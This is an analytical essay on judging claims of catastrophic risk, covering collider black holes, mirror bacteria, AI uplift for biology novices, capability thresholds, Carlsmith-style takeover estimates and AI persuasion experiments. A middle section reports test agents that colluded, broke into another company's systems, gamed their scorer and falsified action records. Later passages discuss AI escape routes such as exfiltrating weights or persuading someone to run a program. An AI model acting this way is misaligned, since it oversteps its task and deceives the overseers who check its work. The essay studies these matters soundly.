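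The usual reassurance was that the Earth has survived being hit by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, in collisions more than seven times as energetic as the collider's. But Giddings and Mangano found a gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep moving at almost the speed of light. The Earth would stop it if it had an electric charge, but a neutral one could pass through in a twentieth of a second. A collider's beams meet head-on, so it could make a black hole slow enough to stay inside the Earth. The Earth's survival therefore doesn't show that a neutral, stable black hole would be harmless.

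Their own argument depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the black hole could destroy the planet. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would make similar black holes in white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars dense enough to stop them. The black holes would destroy these stars in much less than a billion years. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old, so black holes of this kind can't exist. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case.

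Giddings and Mangano cautiously assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside the stars. In their most extreme scenario, no white dwarf about as heavy as the Sun could have lasted more than a few thousand years. Mangano worked at CERN, which had an obvious interest in the answer, but anyone can check the ages of the stars. The survival of white dwarfs is also better evidence than the survival of our own planet, because we would still be here to notice if white dwarfs had been destroyed.

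Even good astronomical evidence may leave open an unacceptably high risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2000) examined two studies of the earlier worry that colliders might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Both studies used astronomical data to put a small upper limit on the risk. If such data showed only that the chance of destroying the world was below one in 50 million, the expected number of deaths could still be as high as 120, with six billion people alive. One of the two teams also had theoretical reasons that it thought strong enough to rule out a catastrophe altogether.

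A safety argument of this kind covers only the energies it considers. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, therefore repeated the analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful. They added natural sources of black holes that earlier studies had not considered, and ruled out stable black holes with an electric charge.

### Mirror life

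Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from one form and its proteins almost entirely from one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because all these molecules would have to reverse at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

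A mirror organism would interact poorly with ordinary life, and for years people drew opposite conclusions from this. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed in *Regenesis* that mirror life could be self-contained and so a safe place for experiments. Others saw that it might also have no natural enemies. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, traces this warning to a 1992 letter in *Science*, which advised anyone planning to synthesise life to consider the matter in detail before starting. Both conclusions were plausible in principle, and for three decades nobody analysed the question thoroughly.

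In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and could spread through many ecosystems. The 38 researchers came from ten countries and included George Church, as well as specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology. Some of the group had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

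Most of the group began as sceptics but changed their minds after examining separately whether mirror bacteria could feed themselves outside a laboratory, whether immune systems would recognise them, and whether predators would keep their numbers down. They concluded that mirror bacteria could find enough food in many places, and that many of the usual defences against bacteria depend on the handedness of molecules. Experiments support some of these steps. Mirror proteins, for example, do not reliably trigger important immune responses. But nobody has tested a whole mirror organism, and the group said only that it could not rule out the worst outcome.

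Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. They asked funders to refuse such work and governments to consider controls on some of the steps towards it. They opposed new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules, which may make useful medicines. They thought mirror bacteria would bring few benefits that people couldn't get in other ways. This matters as much as the biology, because it takes much less evidence to justify giving up something of little value than giving up, say, vaccines. The group thought nobody would be able to make a mirror organism for at least ten years, so there was time to look for mistakes in the analysis.

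The main criticism in later reviews is that little has been measured. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a workshop held at the request of a fund that grew out of the original group. One participant said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was lacking. Another suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a mirror organism, and a third thought it too early to choose ways of reducing the risk. The workshop did not try to reach a consensus. According to *Mirror life at the crossroads*, researchers at two meetings in Japan accepted the need for safety management but wanted an evidence-based framework. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* notes that most discussion so far has been about dangers. These are reasons to be less confident in the warning, but not evidence that mirror bacteria would be safe.

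The most direct test would be to make a mirror bacterium, which is what the warning is about. After the 2006 review of nanotechnology, researchers could instead try to demonstrate the disputed reactions. *Microbial Primer* advises against direct experiments and suggests indirect ones, such as testing how well ordinary bacteria live on mirror-image nutrients. By symmetry, mirror bacteria should live about as well on ordinary nutrients. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting early on laws and treaties, which take years, and not relying heavily on countermeasures.

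Giddings and Mangano found no danger even under the worst assumptions they could make. The biologists could not rule out danger that way, and they had no equivalent of the white dwarfs to check their reasoning against, because nobody has ever found a mirror organism.

### How much does AI help a novice?

Language models can answer difficult questions about biology, so in principle they could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Whether they do depends partly on how much they help amateurs with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' biological safety filters were off. Over eight weeks, everyone attempted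 five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus, without human guidance.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by biology experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people succeeded, four with AI and five without. The forecasters had greatly overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

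However, the trial doesn't show that AI made no difference. With so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages Hong and colleagues tracked, and did somewhat better at growing cells. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is good evidence against the models of mid-2025 having a very large effect for ordinary novices, but weak evidence about more skilled people or the much more capable models of late 2026. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

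AI helped much more in tests on a computer than in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered correctly over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those without. A developer who looked only at such tests would probably overestimate how much AI helped people in a laboratory in 2025.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Developers have to decide how to release a model before anyone can run an eight-week trial on it. Several have therefore adopted capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. To judge whether a model has reached one, they combine question sets, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and sometimes trials with novices. None of these tests measures the danger itself, so the decision depends on how the developer handles unclear results.

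Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, one of the models in Hong and colleagues' trial. It had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the stronger safeguards. The trial later found no significant benefit, but this doesn't show that the decision was a mistake, because the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit and wrongly assuming that a model is safe could be very harmful.

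According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, by September 2026 the company was treating the model as having reached its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold, which covers new types. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests of a model's abilities would give advance warning of a sudden jump. His doubt is reasonable, because a test shows what a model can do now, and a developer needs time to prepare before a jump happens.

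### More software flaws, the same share exploited

In software security, people can measure what happens after AI acquires a dangerous ability. The news site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

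That share shows that finding a flaw is only one step towards an attack. An attacker also needs a reason to use it, a way to reach the vulnerable computers, and enough time before their owners install a repair. But if the share stays the same when the total doubles, the number of flaws that attackers use also doubles. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws include about 1,400 that attackers use, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. The share could also rise as attackers start using the newest flaws. However, most of these flaws were probably in the software already, and defenders can repair a flaw only after someone tells them about it. The figures therefore don't show whether computers have become less safe overall.

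### When AI agents broke the rules

For years, before there was much to observe, people argued that capable AI agents would seek access they weren't supposed to have and deceive anyone checking their work. The power-seeking theorem is one version of this argument. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for six days, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

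OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, some of which were impossible because of a mistake. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Its main aim was to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that the agents could cheat it. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some also learned to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all of them small.

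One incident is enough to refute the claim that AI agents never do such things without someone telling them to. This incident also avoids a problem Großmann raises, that people can call almost any harmful result "misaligned" in hindsight. He argues that we should judge a system against a standard fixed beforehand. Here, that standard was the agents' instruction to use only a particular method.

Estimating a rate from the incident is much harder. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never took part in the exchange. Neither figure predicts how often an agent would break the rules while doing someone's accounts, because these agents often had tasks that could not be completed honestly, while most accounts can be done honestly.

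The agents' motives are also uncertain. Their training had sometimes rewarded working with other agents, and they may have treated each other's messages as instructions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents falsified records to fool the automatic scorer, not people. This differs from scheming in Carlsmith's sense, where an AI behaves well now to gain power later. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

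The findings themselves also warrant caution. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove confidential information, although METR said the report noted any other removals important to its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents made mistakes, and they ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

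The Decoder reports that in May 2026, before the July attack, METR described 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, based on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These cases make it hard to dismiss the attack as a freak result of one company's test. Calculating a rate would also require counting how often agents had a similar opportunity and did not take it.

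## Standards for moving from possible to credible

METR's investigators could read what the agents in the July attack had done. When a claim is about machines nobody has built, people have to judge the argument instead. Six questions are worth asking about a claim that something is impossible, and another six about a claim that something is possible and therefore dangerous.

### Questions for a claim of impossibility

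1. Does the result cover this system, or only arbitrary ones? Nobody can check every possible program for harm, but someone may still be able to check the one they plan to run.
2. Does it rule out approximate success? The shortest delivery route can be very hard to find when a route 1% longer is easy to find.
3. Does it matter at realistic sizes? A task that takes twice as long with each extra item is still easy with ten items.
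4. Does it depend on anything unproved? A result that assumes P ≠ NP is only as secure as that assumption.
5. Would it rule out people too? If people already do the supposedly impossible thing, the argument contains a mistake or doesn't apply.
6. Does the danger, or the safety, require the impossible thing? A burglar doesn't need a key that opens every lock, and a householder doesn't need a lock that stops every burglar.

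Some limits hold up under these questions and are useful to defenders. Suppose an AI's weights fill a trillion bytes and can't be compressed any further. If the only way out of the data centre is a line with a capacity of 30,000 bits per second, then by Shannon's theorem the AI needs more than eight years to copy its weights out, however clever it is. It might send a smaller version of itself or find another way out, so the operators still have to guard against both.

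People who argue that safe AI is impossible often overlook approximate success. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that people's values already differ. A future run by an AI whose values differed from yours only as much as a stranger's do might be no worse for you than one run by strangers. Anyone predicting disaster has to show that engineers will miss human values by too much, and nobody knows how much is too much. Grace compares values to faces. A face without a nose doesn't look human, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. She accepts that the comparison fails if training produces an AI that only pretends to have the right values, because its real ones could then be almost anything.

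### Questions for a claim of possibility

1. What is the route from present conditions to the harm?
2. What evidence supports each step?
3. What money, materials, computing power and help does it take?
4. How long does it take, including any experiments?
5. What will people do to stop it?
6. What observation would lower confidence in it?

A danger becomes a credible threat when someone can describe how it would happen and has evidence for each step. Intelligence can replace some of the resources those steps require, but rarely all of them. Nielsen notes that the physicists who discovered the Higgs boson were very clever and still needed an enormous particle accelerator.

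Countermeasures make forecasting difficult because a convincing warning changes what people do. Nielsen gives the example of the ozone hole, which governments largely dealt with through a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Anyone who had predicted disaster from the trend alone would have been wrong, partly because people believed the warnings. He also dislikes the phrase "probability of doom" because he kept hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own decisions couldn't change the number.

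Grace has a good way of finding observations that would change someone's mind. For each gap she sees in the argument for AI risk, she describes how the world might look if the gap mattered. In one of these worlds, customers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, as early image generators did, and few want systems that pursue goals. Companies have since deployed AI agents on a large scale, so this possibility is less reassuring than it was in 2022. Some reassurance remains, because an agent can finish a task without wanting to control everything that could affect it.

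Demanding a complete recipe for a catastrophe would be unreasonable, since publishing one would be dangerous. But experts can check sensitive details in private, as the physicists did in their classified report on igniting the atmosphere. Many of the steps aren't sensitive. For example, researchers can openly test whether AI agents hide what they have done.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

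Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The first term is just under one in a billion. The second is $0.01 \times 0.001$, or one in 100,000, so the total is about 10,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues use 0.1% for both probabilities, which gives about one in a million.

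A 0.1% estimate for the chance of a serious mistake is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They suggest looking separately at the theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. If these have a 99.9%, 99% and 99.9% chance of being good enough, the chance that at least one is not is 1.2%. People also overestimate their own reliability. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, people who say they are 99% sure of a trivia answer are wrong about 20% of the time.

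Ord and colleagues argue that almost any correction to a risk estimate of one in a billion will raise it, because there is hardly any room below. This is their reply to the objection that a mistake could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. The same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates. If an argument makes disaster 99.9% likely but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and disaster is 20% likely if the argument is flawed, the overall chance is about 92%.

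The formula also applies to claims that something is impossible, since $P(X \mid A) = 0$ removes only the first term. It casts doubt on some very small probabilities from physics too, because the chance that a physicist has made a mistake is far higher. For example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how courts should treat risky experiments, reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who analysed the danger from black holes, once spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$.

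A second, independent argument helps a great deal. Physicists had both Hawking's calculation that small black holes evaporate and the survival of old white dwarfs. If each argument had a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. If there were then a 1% chance of catastrophe, the risk from undetected mistakes would be one in 100 million. But flaws are rarely completely unrelated, because physicists share theories and habits of thought.

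The hardest number to justify is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. A mistake in a proof of safety only returns people to what they had reason to believe without the proof. A bad proof that toasters can't destroy the world doesn't make toasters dangerous. Someone who sets this number at 1% for every imaginable danger will therefore get alarming results that come entirely from that choice.

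### Many steps and many routes

In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of a takeover by power-seeking AI before 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of six steps, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AIs that plan and act strategically at an advanced level | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
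| It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of these AIs seek power and do serious damage | 65% |
| They permanently take power from humanity | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or ruins its future | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%, the figure Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini give in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk. They advise readers to treat these arguments as attempts to show that a catastrophe is plausible, not to prove that it will happen.

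Critics say that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all happening, and people hesitate to assign a step 99% even when that is the right number. The method can also leave out other routes to the same result. A route with five steps, each 50% likely, has about a 3% chance of working, but with 20 independent routes like that, the chance that at least one works is 47%.

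But routes are seldom independent. If all 20 share a first step, such as the AI wanting power at all, the chance falls to about 36%, and no number of extra routes can raise it above 50%. Carlsmith's steps are also broad enough to include many routes, since they allow an AI to take power by any method. The criticism is stronger against someone who multiplies the steps of one detailed story and treats the result as the whole risk. Carlsmith's total does leave out other dangers, such as people deliberately misusing AI.

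*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, multiplies the chances that each route to survival fails, instead of the chances that each step towards disaster occurs. It lists four routes: the science proves too hard, people ban dangerous AI, powerful AIs have goals that leave us alone, or people reliably catch and disable any whose goals do not. Humanity perishes or loses control of its future only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working given that the earlier ones failed, the chance of disaster is about 6%. It is about 66% if each has a 10% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

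This method can mislead in the opposite direction. Cappelen and colleagues mention that hostile AIs might hold one another in check, but they treat this as a special case of human oversight. Counting it as a fifth way to survive, with another 50% chance, would halve the 6%. Failures also tend to occur together, because an AI that fools its trainers is more likely to fool the people watching it later. The arithmetic in both methods is correct as long as each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Someone who gets 5% from Carlsmith's steps and 40% from the survival stories, for the same outcome and period, has used at least one probability they don't believe.

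### When an example turns out not to work

After a physicist cast doubt on Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria, readers disagreed about whether this should make anyone less worried about AI. Some thought confidence in the wider claim about AI risk should fall at least a little, especially since its supporters had used the example so often. Others replied that the bacteria were only an illustration, and that a smarter opponent would find another method.

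*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the chess program Stockfish to defend the idea of an unforeseeable method. It correctly points out that an ordinary player can't predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win. Failing to name the winning move is therefore no evidence that there isn't one.

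How much a failed example matters depends on how much more likely it was to work if the wider claim is true than if it is false. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an AI could take over. If you expected the example to work 80% of the time if an AI could take over, and 20% of the time if it couldn't, its failure should lower your estimate to 20%. If you expected 30% and 20% instead, its failure should lower your estimate only to 47%, though ten such failures, if they were independent, would lower it to 21%. Anyone who says that no failed example could matter must also accept that the examples were never evidence.

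The chess analogy also relies on experience. People know that Stockfish will win because it has beaten people many times under the same rules, but there is no similar record of AIs taking over countries. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* further weakens the comparison by noting that experts can understand most of AlphaZero's moves and that it lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. AlphaZero was also superhuman only when both sides started with equal material. The post puts its rating at about 3,500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points, so by simple subtraction, a three-pawn handicap would bring it down to roughly the level of the best human players. In a real conflict with an AI, people would start with nearly all the factories, power stations and armies.

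An AI can fail at some tasks and still be a dangerous opponent. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes chess positions that Stockfish badly misjudges, even though the program beats every human player. An AI's failures at particular tasks are therefore poor evidence that it would lose a contest. Better evidence comes from contests similar to the one that matters, such as tests of whether AI agents can get past the people and programs guarding a computer system.

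### High stakes and the burden of proof

A stranger asks for your wallet, which contains $10, and promises to repay you tomorrow with something worth a quadrillion dollars. You think there is a one in a trillion chance that he can do it. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of $1,000, so apparently you should hand over the wallet. This is Pascal's mugging, which *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* describes as a finite version of Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God. If you refuse because the odds are too low, the mugger can promise more.

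Some people think that worrying about AI is the same mistake. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the claimed chances of an AI disaster are far from tiny. It also argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be for people to take it seriously. For example, Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as seeing a "25 percent chance that things go really really badly". But a mugger could also claim a 25% chance of paying, so the reply is only as good as the evidence for such numbers.

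The source of a probability matters as well as its size. The chance of a very large asteroid hitting the Earth in any year is around one in a billion, and astronomers can support that figure by counting asteroids and craters, whereas you made up the mugger's one in a trillion. Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* observes that people can reason reasonably well about odds of one in 100, or even one in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves at one in a billion. That is a good reason to ignore arguments that need a tiny invented probability and a huge prize, but it doesn't apply to someone who can defend a 1% chance.

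People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. *The basic argument for AI safety* claims that because nothing in principle prevents superintelligence, reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. A critic replied that it is very unlikely to arrive in any particular decade. Neither argument is enough. Nothing in principle prevents a city on the Moon either, but that isn't evidence of when one will be built. And the critic treats this decade like any other, even though AI systems have just proved major theorems.

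Cappelen and colleagues want sceptics to explain how humanity will survive, instead of only criticising the case for danger. Sceptics can fairly answer that the case has gaps. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says the book's central claim depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman AI is built.

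A danger that hasn't been proved may still be real, so neither side should win by default. The evidence needed for a precaution should depend on what the precaution costs. If a safety test would halve a 1% chance of a $100 billion accident, it is worth up to $500 million, even though the accident will probably never happen. Banning a whole technology costs far more and needs much stronger evidence, unless the technology has little to offer, as with mirror bacteria.

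In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to base policy on. Forecasters have no sufficiently similar past cases or tested theory to work from, so they must rely on personal judgement, which nobody can check for an event this rare. The trial with biology novices supports Narayanan and Kapoor's caution, since even skilled forecasters greatly overestimated how many people would succeed.

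*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that officials often have to work with rough probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. It cites the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 without large statistical trials. But those engineers did have physical evidence, including damaged seals from earlier flights, and that was a better reason to delay than any exact percentage. Officials can likewise act on AI risk without first settling the exact probability. Requiring companies to report serious incidents makes sense whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20%, but a measure that is worthwhile only above 15% should wait for better evidence.

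### Could an AI persuade anyone of anything?

Words change people's minds. The number of messages of a given length is finite, so the words that would change your mind must be among them, and a sufficiently intelligent AI could find them. Some people conclude from this that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, including letting it out of a secure computer.

A complete list of messages must contain the one that works best on you, but even that one may not work, so the argument fails even as a claim about what exists. If a message that works does exist, a program still has to find it. The program can test a billion passwords on a copy of a file, but it can't test a billion messages on the same person, because the person remembers the earlier attempts. It would have to predict the reaction from a very good model of that person, or from what worked on others.

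Experiments give a much better idea of what AI can do than in-principle arguments do. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model moved them about 12 points further than a control group. Giving a model information about the person added less than half a point on average, which suggests that tailoring the words to each person was not the main source of persuasion. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added more than two points. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points, although the researchers found no reliable gain from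 size among the models that AI companies had trained for release.

AI is already more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with human persuaders competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and most returned for a second round after eight hours of coaching that included practice against the AI.

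| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| AI | about 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Of the people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, which is remarkable for a short chat, though about half still didn't support it. The debaters had picked the ten policies because they could argue for them well, so the experiment didn't test whether AI can persuade people of any position at all. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted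 again five to ten months later.

Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act are different skills. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. In the study with canvassers, an AI also got people to give away more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. These are small actions, and weak evidence about whether an AI could get a guard to break the rules.

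All these experiments paid people to sit through a conversation about the topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested an AI that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some voters, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally over eight weeks. Others used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

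The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of quiet persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. The open conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while quiet persuasion shifted it by one, too little to distinguish from chance. The chatbot found a chance to raise the subject in only 3.4% of the quiet conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw it come up. Even those who saw the chatbot's arguments moved much less than people who had the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. People in the quiet group were also more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company could push harder, but Velez and colleagues point out that this would make the effort easier to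 detect.

There is good evidence that AI can shift many people's opinions in a conversation they agree to have, but no evidence that it can persuade any person of any claim. The stronger claim would become more believable if newer models reliably persuaded firm opponents, if the effects stopped fading, or if personal information began to make a large difference. The experiments can't rule out that a far more capable AI would do these things.

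But a dangerous plan may not need that much. Suppose an AI needs one person to run a program for it, and only one person in 1,000 would agree. If it can write to 10,000 people, it should expect about ten to agree and will almost certainly find at least one. Each recipient could also report the AI, so the outcome may depend on how quickly a report reaches someone who can shut it down.
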